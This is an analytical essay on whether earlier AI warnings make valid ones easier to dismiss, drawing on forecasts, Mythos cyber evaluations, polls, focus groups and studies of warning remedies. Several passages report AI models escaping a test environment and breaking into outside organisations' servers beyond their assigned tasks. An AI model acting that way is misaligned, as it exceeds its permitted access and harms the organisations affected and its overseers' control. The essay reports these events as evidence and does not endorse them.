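Warnings that AI misinformation would have a large effect in 2024 appear to have been wrong. In January of that year, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation, made worse by AI, as the most serious global risk of the next two years, citing the many elections due in that period. In December, Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated during the year's major elections. Meta had an interest in reporting a low figure, and its fact-checkers may have missed the best fakes. But there is little sign that AI decided any major election that year, and Second Thoughts quotes an *AI 2027* author as conceding that AI propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared".

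Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, made one of the clearest failed forecasts about jobs. In 2016 he said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do the job better within five years, or perhaps ten. Five years later radiologists were still in short supply. The error matters more for his credibility than it would for most people's, because he has since become one of the most prominent people to warn of extinction from AI. It shows that he can misjudge how quickly a new ability will change a profession, but it is weaker evidence about whether very capable AI would be dangerous.

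The deadlines for the larger forecasts have not yet passed. In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, so his forecast runs until 2030. Westenberg's *Everything is (going to be) awesome* describes a fictional dispatch from June 2028, written by the firm Citrini Research, in which unemployment has reached 10.2%. Investors took the story seriously enough that software and payments companies lost more than $200 billion in market value in a day.

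### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model had found thousands of software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It warned that the consequences could be severe if such abilities spread, and gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first.

Many people suspected that the warnings about Claude Mythos were a sales pitch. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport argued that earlier models could already find similar software flaws. Mythos scored 83.1% on a hacking test, compared with 66.6% for Anthropic's previous model. Newport called this "solid incremental progress", but the failure rate had roughly halved. Newport also cited an experiment in which small, cheap models found the same flaws. A reader objected that the experimenters had shown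 those models the faulty piece of code, often with a hint, whereas Mythos had to search whole programs.

A month later, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that some security specialists thought the wider reaction was overblown. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that early users still had to direct such models and check their findings. Critics had called Rob Wiblin's own video about the model alarmist, but in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* even he said he was "50/50" on the question.

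Independent testers at the British government's AI Security Institute were more impressed. Their report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, found that the model was clearly better at attacks that required many stages. The institute had itself underestimated the pace of progress. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, it estimated in November 2025 that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, and in February shortened that to 4.7 months. Mythos then exceeded even the faster trend.

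The fullest review is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It distinguished finding a flaw from writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of one. On about 15 tests, mostly of exploit writing, Mythos was around seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months.

The evidence on how well Mythos could find flaws was less clear. In May, 21 large organisations recorded serious flaws at more than three times their 2025 rate. But Anthropic was giving away up to $100 million of computing for the search, and older models might have found as much with the same budget. In curl, a heavily checked program, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were not just "hype".

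Anthropic's claim about what the model could do was therefore largely right, at least for exploits. Its claim about severe consequences is harder to judge, because the restricted release was meant to prevent them. If defenders repaired flaws that criminals would otherwise have used, the warning helped prevent some of the harm it predicted, but as with the Y2K repairs, nobody can measure how much.

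*Dear AI Companies*, by Newport, criticizes the companies' conduct. Newport compares them to a carmaker announcing that its trucks might burst into flames and that it can do nothing about it. That is a good reason to ask why the company still sells the trucks, but not a reason to think they are safe. The warning also no longer depends on Anthropic's word. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks. Uren (2026) explains in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the agencies no longer believed anyone could keep these abilities out of the wrong hands.

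Events that summer tested the warnings in a different way. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Days later, Anthropic said that three of its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during testing, and Meta reported a similar case in August. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) notes that people had disabled some of the safeguards in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. Even so, the models had gone beyond their assigned tasks and got into real systems. In April, Newport had cited Hugging Face's chief executive, among others, to play down Mythos.

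In April Anthropic had mostly worried about what attackers might do with such a model. The summer's incidents better fit a warning from around 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that intelligent machines would pursue their own objectives and that people would be unable to stop them. The incidents support his first claim more than his second.

### Did AI safety advocates cry wolf?

At a conference in December 2024, the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose said that safety advocates had a crying-wolf problem, because AI systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world". In March 2026, the writer Casey Mock called their predictions "nearly without exception, wrong" in an essay quoted at length in New Savanna's *The unexpected consequences of Doomer propaganda* (2026). Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI hype, agreed with Mock in *How AGI-is-nigh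 doomers own-goaled humanity* and feared that nobody would listen when truly human-level AI arrived.

In December 2024, a defender of the AI safety movement asked on Twitter for any specific prediction of an AI catastrophe that events had since disproved, and received none that met that description. The search was weak because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and many of them were sympathetic. It was also narrow, since it left out failed forecasts about elections and radiologists, and a broader list gives a more mixed result.

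| Warning | Date given | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will outperform radiologists (2016) | 2021, or perhaps 2026 | Wrong about the first date |
| GPT-2 could spread fake news and spam (2019) | None | Premature |
| Pause letter and extinction statement (2023) | None | Undated |
| AI fakes will disrupt elections (2024) | 2024 | Mostly wrong |
| AI will write 90% of code (2025) | September 2025 | Premature |
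| *AI 2027* (2025) | 2027 | Early parts slow but mostly right, the rest not yet due |
| Unemployment of 10 to 20% (2025) | 2026 to 2030 | Not yet due |
| Mythos is a leap in hacking ability (2026) | Immediate | Borne out for exploits, unclear for finding flaws |
| Severe harm if Mythos's abilities spread (2026) | None | Possibly averted in part |
| AI agents could take over the internet (Amodei, September 2026) | March to September 2027 | Not yet due |

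Nothing in the table supports "nearly without exception". Mock's main example is that safety advocates never foresaw that Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, would try to take control of Anthropic's technology. If he is right, they failed to warn of a real event, which is different from raising a false alarm. Marcus has a better target. In the summer of 2025 he attacked forecasts that human-level AI was two or three years away. But those forecasts were for 2027 and 2028, so in March 2026 it was too soon to count them as failures.

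Roose's remark is a fair criticism of anyone who said a particular model would end the world, but hardly any prominent advocate said that. It is a weak criticism of people who gave that outcome a small probability, or who said the danger would grow with later systems.

Undated warnings raise a different problem, because the passage of time can't prove them wrong. Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control, and 75 years without a takeover have not refuted him. Those who signed the extinction statement also can't claim credit for accuracy, because no outcome so far could have counted against them. Opponents have to attack the argument instead. A range of dates is more useful because it can eventually be tested. In 2023 Hinton expected AI smarter than people within five to 20 years, which nobody can call a failure before 2043. The defender who searched Twitter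 accepted a shorter deadline, and said the charge of crying wolf would be fair if no AI capable of overpowering humanity appeared within ten years.

### Confident dismissals

People who played down AI have also made mistakes. In his 2025 essays, Marcus wrote that he was "hard-pressed to find any domain" where language models acted without human intervention, and saw little evidence that they could compete with human experts except at menial work such as completing lines of code. He was describing the systems of the day, so later progress does not make the description wrong. But he used it to argue that rapid progress was implausible, and within about a year models were breaking into companies that nobody had asked them to attack.

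*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores ten predictions about what AI would not be able to do that year. One was that AI without special training would not play a video game like Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old. In June, Anthropic's model Fable finished one of the Pokémon games in about 50 hours.

The journalist Dylan Matthews made a larger error. In 2015 he argued in Vox that worries about AI were diverting effective altruists, who try to do the most good with their money and time, from helping the world's poorest people. In 2026 he wrote that he had plainly been wrong to dismiss the technology. He had reasoned that if AI were so important, mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be preparing for it. He now thinks those groups were poor at prediction or not much interested in it. He limited his retraction to the question of AI's importance. The people he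 had dismissed were right that AI would matter enormously, but they disagreed among themselves about how dangerous it would be, and its rapid progress has not settled that.

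## Would past AI warnings make a valid one easier to dismiss in a crisis?

Past AI warnings would probably make a valid one easier for some people to dismiss, mainly those who already distrust the people giving it. But the warning that drew by far the most attention came after years of others, so the public has not simply grown tired of them. In a crisis, a decision-maker's own opinion of the AI system and what would be lost by switching it off could easily matter more than the warner's record.

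### A hundred million views

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent about three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that AI's own developers sincerely thought it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared the post's reach with that of earlier ones. Jan Leike's post about resigning from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", drew about one million in two days. Coxon's post passed 100 million within days.

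If people had become less interested with each warning that did not come true, Coxon's should have attracted the least attention. He was also less senior than several earlier warners, so his rank doesn't explain the response. His colleagues' support may have helped. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. Fortune (2026) noted that most public criticism of this kind had been aimed at OpenAI, so criticism from inside Anthropic may have been more striking.

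Lichtenberg suggests two other explanations. The first is that public opinion had turned against AI companies' data centres. Pollsters date the change to February and March 2026, about when Sharma resigned, and by September, 64% of people in one survey said that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing. But 77% were worried about electricity prices, which is different from fearing extinction. The second is an availability cascade, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a claim coming to seem more plausible as people keep hearing it. If that happened here, the earlier warnings may have helped Coxon by making the idea familiar, which is the opposite of a cry-wolf effect. However, a cascade can start for trivial reasons, such as the timing of a post, so one huge success is weak evidence about how people would receive the next warning.

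A widely read post doesn't necessarily change what people believe or do. Some people read a post to laugh at it, and a person can believe every word and do nothing. Polls on extinction can't show whether Coxon changed many minds, because their questions were worded differently. In a survey from autumn 2025 reported by Android Central, 53% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. In early June, only 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought extinction was likely, according to *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026). A week after Coxon's post, about two-thirds of Americans told another pollster that there was at least a moderate risk, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

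Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Coxon's post and the summer's break-ins by AI models both came between the two polls. The question was about daily life, so fear of extinction could have risen without affecting the answers, but the result gives no sign of a general change in opinion about AI.

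Believing that AI is dangerous also doesn't necessarily make people want urgent action. Only 6% of the voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all those polled thought extinction was likely but did not name AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) suggests one reason is that most people find AI only modestly useful, like a cleverer Google search. People may find it hard to fear a technology that does everyday tasks badly, such as planning a holiday.

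### Famous names and a real break-in

In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious tested warnings about AI on conservative and liberal focus groups, with separate groups for men and women. Participants turned a dial to show how they felt about each message as they heard it. The firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds. In the first, participants heard that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

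In the second round, Engagious replaced the three names with an account of how OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the story had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that people no longer saw the future dangers as implausible fearmongering.

This evidence is useful because it concerns AI warnings and people who were initially sceptical of them. But Engagious changed several things at once. In the second script, it also acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced a claim that AI was making people dumber with one that AI was dehumanising. The firm gives no sample sizes, and focus groups are too small and too unlike the general population to show how many Americans would react the same way. Engagious also wanted a message that would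 build support for safety rules, so it had some reason to welcome one that worked.

The tests can't show why the three names failed with conservatives either. Participants may have remembered earlier predictions that did not come true, suspected a sales pitch, or disliked the men. Only the first would be a cry-wolf effect. Participants supported the six policies that Engagious tested whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so people can evidently back precautions without that fear.

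An earlier test also suggests that it is hard to persuade people with warnings about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages about AI and asked which in each set would most and least persuade them to act, for instance by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about extinction scored lowest. This method only ranks messages against each other, so people may have found the extinction messages persuasive, but less so than the others. The test also took place in October 2025, before the break-ins gave campaigners a real incident to describe.

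### Whom people trust about AI

Americans say they trust independent researchers more than AI companies. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults, university researchers were the most trusted source of guidance on AI safety, followed by international bodies and researchers at non-profits. One in five people trusted nobody, and the share was higher among conservatives (29%) and people who were very concerned about AI's long-term effects (30%). Some of the people most worried about AI may therefore be among the least likely to trust an expert's warning.

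Americans trust the heads of AI companies much less. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in them, yet 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, so at least 47% were both distrustful and concerned. Distrust of the best-known warners has not led most people to dismiss the danger. It may even add to their fear, since a person who thinks a company is reckless has more reason to worry about what it builds.

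People can also distrust someone's judgement or motives in general and still think a particular statement is sincere. According to The Express Tribune, about half of Americans thought AI leaders who warned of extinction believed what they were saying, while 26% called the warnings marketing.

### Are the warnings sales talk?

Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, supports the quarter of Americans who suspect marketing by pointing out that Anthropic and OpenAI were both considering enormous sales of shares to the public. Investors want to own the most powerful technology in history, and a warning that it could end civilisation implies that it can also do everyday work such as answering emails. Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, accepts that the risks may be real and says that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising, even if nobody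 intended it as an advertisement.

If a company would issue the same warning about a harmless product, the warning is no evidence either way about whether the product is safe. Some statements by company staff would also be odd as advertising, such as Hubinger's statement that Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems.

Coxon answered that he had given up money to speak. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he said he had resigned two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. Daniel Kokotajlo made a similar sacrifice in 2024, when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. Giving up a large sum to say something is good evidence of honesty but not of competence. Coxon had been at Anthropic for only about four months, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026), and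 he became famous overnight, so a determined cynic could still find a motive. His sacrifice is also no evidence that Altman or Amodei are sincere, since they still run companies that would profit from a higher valuation.

Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, accuses those who warn about AI of both sales talk and crying wolf. Jones complains that Coxon gave no evidence and little detail about how AI would kill everyone, and that years of similar claims have left the public unsure what to believe. The essay does not measure public belief, but it shows how a sceptic may count false alarms. Alongside warnings about jobs and loss of control, Jones lists Bill Gates's 2004 prediction that spam would disappear within two years, Mark Zuckerberg's promises about the metaverse, and Musk's forecast of a man on Mars.

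None of those three predictions was a warning, and Coxon didn't make any of them. The cry-wolf effect is supposed to come from earlier false alarms by the same source, but listeners decide who counts as the same source. If they treat everyone in the technology industry as a single source, they will hold other people's mistakes against a careful newcomer. His own accuracy won't protect him, because other people will keep making bad predictions.

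### The Pentagon's answer

Two days after Coxon's post, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, rejected its warning at a defence conference. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) quotes him saying it was easy to get caught in a "doom loop" about unemployment and the destruction of humanity. He said the post combined people's fears of data centres and of change. He thought the free market, cooperation within the industry and contact with government could reduce the harms.

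In these reported remarks, Michael attributed the warning to emotion, which allowed him to dismiss it without discussing whether it was true. He did not complain of earlier false alarms. He also had a history with Coxon's former employer, Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *美国防部高官公开驳斥AI“末日论”，称担忧源于对变革的恐惧* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic had asked the Pentagon not to use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the software for "all lawful purposes" and rejected these terms as an infringement of military authority. Michael helped lead the negotiations, which then broke down.

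The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled for the company on one designation. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the judge considered it unconstitutional retaliation for what Anthropic had said. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

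The courts were deciding what the government could lawfully do, not whether anyone's warnings about AI were correct. But the dispute could affect how officers receive a warning from Anthropic in wartime. A company usually knows its own model best, yet the government has officially described Anthropic's influence over its model as a danger. If Anthropic urged the military to stop using the model, an officer could take that as proof of the danger. By September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, so the company might well be warning about a competitor's system, which would give officers reason to suspect a commercial motive as well.

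Other politicians took Coxon more seriously. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on a bill to pause AI development. Michael's reaction shows how a warning can fail with one important official, but Washington as a whole might respond differently.

### A commander, an adviser and an AI system

A crisis involving military AI is no longer hard to imagine. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026) describes an incident from that spring, first reported by CNN, in which an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to produce an intelligence report. The report indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. Biddle writes that the model almost misled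 the United States into starting a war, and complains that talk of future doomsdays distracts people from such cases.

Suppose, then, that a fleet at war uses an AI system to decide which approaching ships are hostile. A technical adviser tells the commander that the system can't be trusted. If the adviser is right and the system stays on, it will lead the fleet to sink a neutral ship and bring another country into the war, at a cost of 100 units. Switching it off would prevent this, but crews would have to identify ships by hand. That would cost 5 units during a lull, and 40 during an enemy attack, when slower decisions would lose ships. By the cost-loss rule, the commander should switch the system off during a lull if the chance that it is unreliable is above 5%, and during an attack if the chance is above 40%. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

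The chance that a warning is correct depends partly on what the commander thought before hearing it and partly on the adviser's record. Suppose two advisers both issue warnings for 80% of unreliable systems. The one with a good record also issues them for 10% of sound systems, while the one with a poor record does so for 40%.

| Chance of an unreliable system before the warning | After a warning from an adviser with a good record | After a warning from an adviser with a poor record |
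|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.5% | 2% |
| 5% | 30% | 9.5% |
| 20% | 67% | 33% |

A commander who starts at 5% should make the same decision whichever adviser gives the warning. A poor record cuts the commander's estimate by about two-thirds, from 30% to 9.5%, but even 9.5% is high enough to justify switching the system off during a lull, and even 30% is too low to justify it during an attack. The record would change this commander's decision only if the loss from switching off were between 9.5 and 30 units.

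The record changes the decision in two of the six combinations of starting belief and loss from switching off. During a lull, a commander who starts at 1% should heed the good adviser and ignore the poor one. During an attack, the same is true of a commander who starts at 20%. The second case is the dangerous one, because a commander who wrongly treats a good adviser as a poor one leaves the system on when it has a 67% chance of being unreliable. The expected loss is then 67 units, compared with 40 for switching off.

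A commander could easily make this mistake by counting false alarms as Jones does. The adviser may never have been wrong about a naval system, but the commander may remember the pause letter, a viral resignation and some bad forecasts about jobs, and dismiss the adviser as one more alarmist. Most of the best-known AI warnings concerned future systems or gave no date, so they are poor evidence of how often this adviser raises false alarms. Even the adviser's own warnings that did not come true should matter little if each gave only a small probability.

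The commander's existing beliefs about AI can matter more than the adviser's record. A commander who starts at 1% and hears the good adviser reaches 7.5%, while one who starts at 5% and hears the poor adviser reaches 9.5%. If news of a real failure, such as the report about the Chinese ship, raised the commander's starting estimate from 1% to 5%, it would help a warning slightly more than replacing a poor adviser with a good one. This fits the Engagious result, in which a real break-in persuaded people whom famous names had not. Months of good performance by the system would have the opposite effect, and the commander might have stopped thinking about the problem at all before the warning came.

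In war, a commander also has reason to doubt a good adviser, because the enemy would like the system switched off and might feed the adviser false evidence. If the commander thinks there is a 30% chance of this, whether or not the system is sound, a warning from the good adviser raises the commander's estimate that the system is unsound from 5% to only about 11%. Most of the advantage of the adviser's good record is lost. This kind of suspicion can arise without any earlier false alarms, and Stalin dismissed warnings from good agents in 1941 for much the same reason.

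The commander may therefore be sensible to reject a valid warning. If there is a 30% chance that the system is unreliable, keeping it on during an attack is the better choice, even though it will sometimes lead to the sinking of a neutral ship and an inquiry will find that the adviser had warned of the risk in writing.

### Direct evidence and analogies

Those who fear a serious cry-wolf effect can point to October 1973, when Israel's leaders deferred to an intelligence chief who had gained standing by dismissing the previous alarm. Michael could gain standing similarly, because each year without a catastrophe will make his remarks about a doom loop look wiser, whether or not the danger is growing. Laboratory and hospital studies also suggest that people respond less readily to a source that is often wrong. A commander under attack has little time to check a warning and may have to rely on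 a quick judgement about the warner.

All of that evidence is by analogy, and some of the analogies are weak. The nurses and students soon found out which alarms were false, but nobody yet knows whether most warnings about extinction were false. The nurses are a better comparison if the adviser works on the commander's staff and objects to the system every week. After 20 objections and no accidents, the commander may well be slow to read the next one.

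Other analogies suggest that past false alarms need not make a valid warning easier to dismiss. Israel's leaders acted within hours when their best spy warned them again in October 1973, despite his false alarm that spring. In the largest tornado surveys, people in counties with more false alarms were no less likely to have acted on a warning. Most officials who doubted the American warnings about Ukraine in 2022 had reasons unrelated to earlier mistakes.

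The direct evidence about AI favors those who expect a small effect. Attention has grown, concern is widespread, and the danger has not become a strongly partisan issue. The Express Tribune reports that 60% of Donald Trump's voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris's, although Trump himself has played down the danger. But telling a pollster that AI is frightening is easy, and polls can't show what a commander would do if he had to give up a weapon in the middle of a battle.

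None of these polls or message tests isolates the effect of past warnings, either. To do that, researchers could remind only some participants of earlier AI warnings that had not come true, then give everyone the same new warning. They would also need to test several kinds of new warning, because people who reject one kind may accept another. Jones scorns forecasts of extinction but calls the risk of rogue AI attacking critical infrastructure serious, so he might be quite willing to listen to an adviser who reported such an attack.

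## What helps a valid warning to be believed?

Stating the probability of a danger has the best experimental support of any remedy. But it may do little once people have lost trust, and a low probability can discourage a precaution worth taking. Independent checking of the warning probably helps more when the warner has low status or a poor record. Legal protection and confidential channels make it safer to speak, but they don't ensure that anyone believes the warning.

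| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Test in a real emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Stating a probability | False alarms | Little, mostly laboratory games |
| Graded alert levels | False alarms | In use, but tours of a New Zealand volcano continued in 2019 |
| Explaining false alarms, counting near misses | False alarms | None known |
| Published forecasting record | False alarms, low status | None known |
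| Independent confirmation | Low status, suspected motives | Partly successful before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine |
| Giving something up in order to warn | Suspected motives | None known |
| Devil's advocate unit | Fixed ideas | Failed in Israel in 2023 |
| Confidential reporting, whistleblower law | Punishment | Meant for use before an emergency |
| Outside auditors | Low status, suspected motives | None known for AI |

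### A 20% chance of ice

Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, tested the effect of stating probabilities, using an earlier version of the road-salting game they later used to study false alarms. In the first experiment, which LeClerc (2014) details in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, 304 students decided on each of 120 winter days whether to spend $1,000 on salt or risk a $6,000 penalty, so salting was worth the money when the chance of freezing was at least 17%. Everyone saw a forecast temperature. Some students also saw the chance of freezing, and others saw advice based on the 17% threshold.

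The table gives results for students who started with the more accurate forecasts.

| What students saw besides the temperature | Average daily shortfall from the best possible choices | Trust (1 to 5) | Failed to salt when the chance was 17–23% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $330 | 2.14 | 51% |
| Advice | $293 | 2.21 | 51% |
| "20% chance" | $223 | 2.58 | 65% |
| "20 out of 100 days like this" | $205 | 2.82 | 54% |

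Probabilities also helped when the forecasts got worse. Partway through, the average error doubled to about 6.5°F. After that, on days when salting was the right choice, students who saw no probabilities salted less often than before (58%, down from 63%), while those who saw them salted more often (72%, up from 64%). Part of that rise occurred because the displayed chance of freezing was higher on the later days.

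Among other students, who started with the inaccurate forecasts, stating a probability made no significant difference to decisions or trust, even after the forecasts improved. A source may therefore gain little by starting to give probabilities only after a run of errors.

The last column of the table shows that students who saw a percentage were the most likely to skip a precaution worth taking, probably because 20% sounded too small to bother with. This is a problem for anyone warning of an unlikely disaster. Adding advice to the probability didn't clearly solve it. LeClerc considered the combination valuable, but *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2011) reported that it did no better overall than probabilities alone.

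### Will a politician act on "20%"?

Many advisers believe that politicians treat a hedged warning as permission to do nothing. Officials themselves sometimes ask for less detail. In 2013 Major General Michael Walsh of the US Army Corps of Engineers told meteorologists that 61 models of a storm's track didn't help, and that "we need less data and more decision-level information" (quoted by LeClerc).

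Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested a version of this objection on national security professionals in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017). Participants who read numerical probabilities instead of vague words were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering more information. That caution is sensible if the action is an air strike, but it could mean waiting too long if the action is a precaution with its own risks, such as calling up reserves. The cases were also invented and the participants had no voters to answer to, so the experiment can't establish how a minister would behave.

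A warner could state both the probability of the event and the probability above which action is justified: "There is a 20% chance of a flood, and evacuation is justified above 5%." The politician can then see why a small number matters. LeClerc's second experiment came close to testing this. Some students received an explanation of the 17% rule, but their trust and decisions were no better than those of students who got the advice without an explanation. However, these students never saw the daily chance of freezing, so they could not apply the rule themselves.

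### Volcano alerts and near misses

Volcanologists face an extreme version of the false-alarm problem because eruptions are rare and hard to predict. Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026), in *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, applied machine-learning forecasts to past records from five volcanoes. At Ontake in Japan, where an eruption killed 63 people in 2014, forecasts could have cut losses by about 90%, despite 40 false alarms for a single eruption, because closing a summit trail costs little. For Whakaari, an island volcano in New Zealand, the researchers assumed that a false alarm costs $0.5 million and that one missed eruption in five causes a $20 million loss. On those figures, eight false alarms cost as much as one missed eruption does on average.

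These savings depend on people still obeying the fortieth alert. Ardid and colleagues suggest presenting alerts as levels of risk, like fire-danger ratings, so that a quiet week doesn't look like a failed prediction. They also suggest keeping an alert on until the forecast has stayed below the threshold for several days, so that each brief rise doesn't set off a new alarm. At Whakaari, such an alert would have been on for 118 of 1,645 days, including the period before the December 2019 eruption, which killed 22 people. The researchers assumed that the public would respond to the alerts but did not test this.

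Whakaari is also a reason to doubt that a graded scale is enough. New Zealand already had one, and its monitoring agency had raised the island's alert level three weeks before the eruption, but tour companies kept taking visitors there. People can see from a scale that the danger has grown, but they also need to know at which level to stay away. Fire-danger ratings often come with rules, such as a ban on campfires.

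Forecasters could also change how they score warnings. Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues argued in *False Alarms and Close Calls* (2007) for recognising close calls instead of sorting every warning into right or wrong. Suppose that on 20 of the flood office's 60 false-alarm days, the river rose to within a foot of the top of its banks. If the office counted those days separately, plain false alarms would fall from 75% of its warnings to 50%. Residents might well accept this, since they could see how high the river had risen.

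The office would have to define a close call beforehand, or it could excuse any failed warning by saying the river had nearly flooded. Likewise, the break-ins by AI models in the summer of 2026 are good evidence for the warnings of people who had said that such incidents would come before a loss of control, but weaker evidence for the warnings of people who made that connection only afterwards. A near miss can also reassure people, as the damaged O-rings reassured NASA.

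Mileti and Sorensen thought that false alarms do little harm if people understand why they happened. The South Carolina evacuations of 1996 are consistent with this, but they are weak evidence that an official explanation helps, because nobody compared families who knew where the storm had gone with families who didn't.

### Records, second opinions and sacrifices

A warner can build credibility by publishing forecasts and letting others score them. A common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. Suppose three people give probabilities for 50 possible accidents, of which ten happen. The one who said 20% every time scores 0.16, the one who always said 0% scores 0.20, and the one who always said 90% scores 0.65. A warner who honestly gives a small probability therefore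 scores better than one who exaggerates the risk or dismisses it.

Scoring forecasts is much less useful for rare disasters. If the true chance is 1%, a person who says so can expect a score of 0.0099, while one who says the disaster will never happen can expect 0.0100. Telling these two people apart reliably would take well over a thousand such forecasts. Scoring can identify people who are good at predicting AI's hacking ability or next year's incidents, but it gives little direct evidence about who is right on extinction.

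Independent confirmation can help even a warner with a bad record. In the naval example, the good adviser's warning raised the commander's estimate from 5% to 30%, below the 40% needed to justify switching the system off during an attack. If a second, equally good adviser tested the system separately and agreed, the estimate would rise to 77%. Even if the first warning came from the adviser with the poor record, the second adviser's agreement would raise the estimate above the threshold, to 46%.

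But the second adviser must actually be independent of the first. Before the invasion of Iraq, seemingly well-supported claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories rested largely on one informant, code-named Curveball, who later admitted lying. If both naval advisers relied on the same faulty test, the commander should keep the estimate at 30%.

A warner's sacrifice may also help persuade politicians to act. In *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, LaCasse relays a report that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was a large part of the motive for a bipartisan AI safety bill that three senators were negotiating. The claim comes from unnamed people close to the talks, and the summer's break-ins had already worried Congress, so it is hard to say how much his sacrifice added. Sacrifice is also a harsh remedy, because most employees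 will say nothing if politicians listen only to those who give up a fortune.

### The officer whose job was to disagree

After the surprise attack of 1973, Israel set up a military intelligence unit to challenge the prevailing view. The unit was still doing so fifty years later. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* reports that the unit's commander argued four times in late September 2023 that Hamas would soon start a confrontation. He thought Hamas was alarmed by Israel's progress towards normal relations with Saudi Arabia and by signs of recovery in the rival Palestinian Authority. Two of the warnings were written notes, dated 21 and 26 September, which he said went to all the senior decision-makers.

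He described all this in a letter he wrote two months after the attack, though others can check the notes. His thesis was also fairly general, since "a confrontation" could have meant rocket fire rather than an invasion, but it directly challenged the army's belief that Hamas was deterred.

The unit's low status was part of the problem. Bar (2024) writes in *7 October* that the army had cut the unit's staff and lowered its commander's rank, and that the unit had lost its relevance by the time of the attack. According to The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later*, the unit had only a handful of people left, and senior officials ignored both notes.

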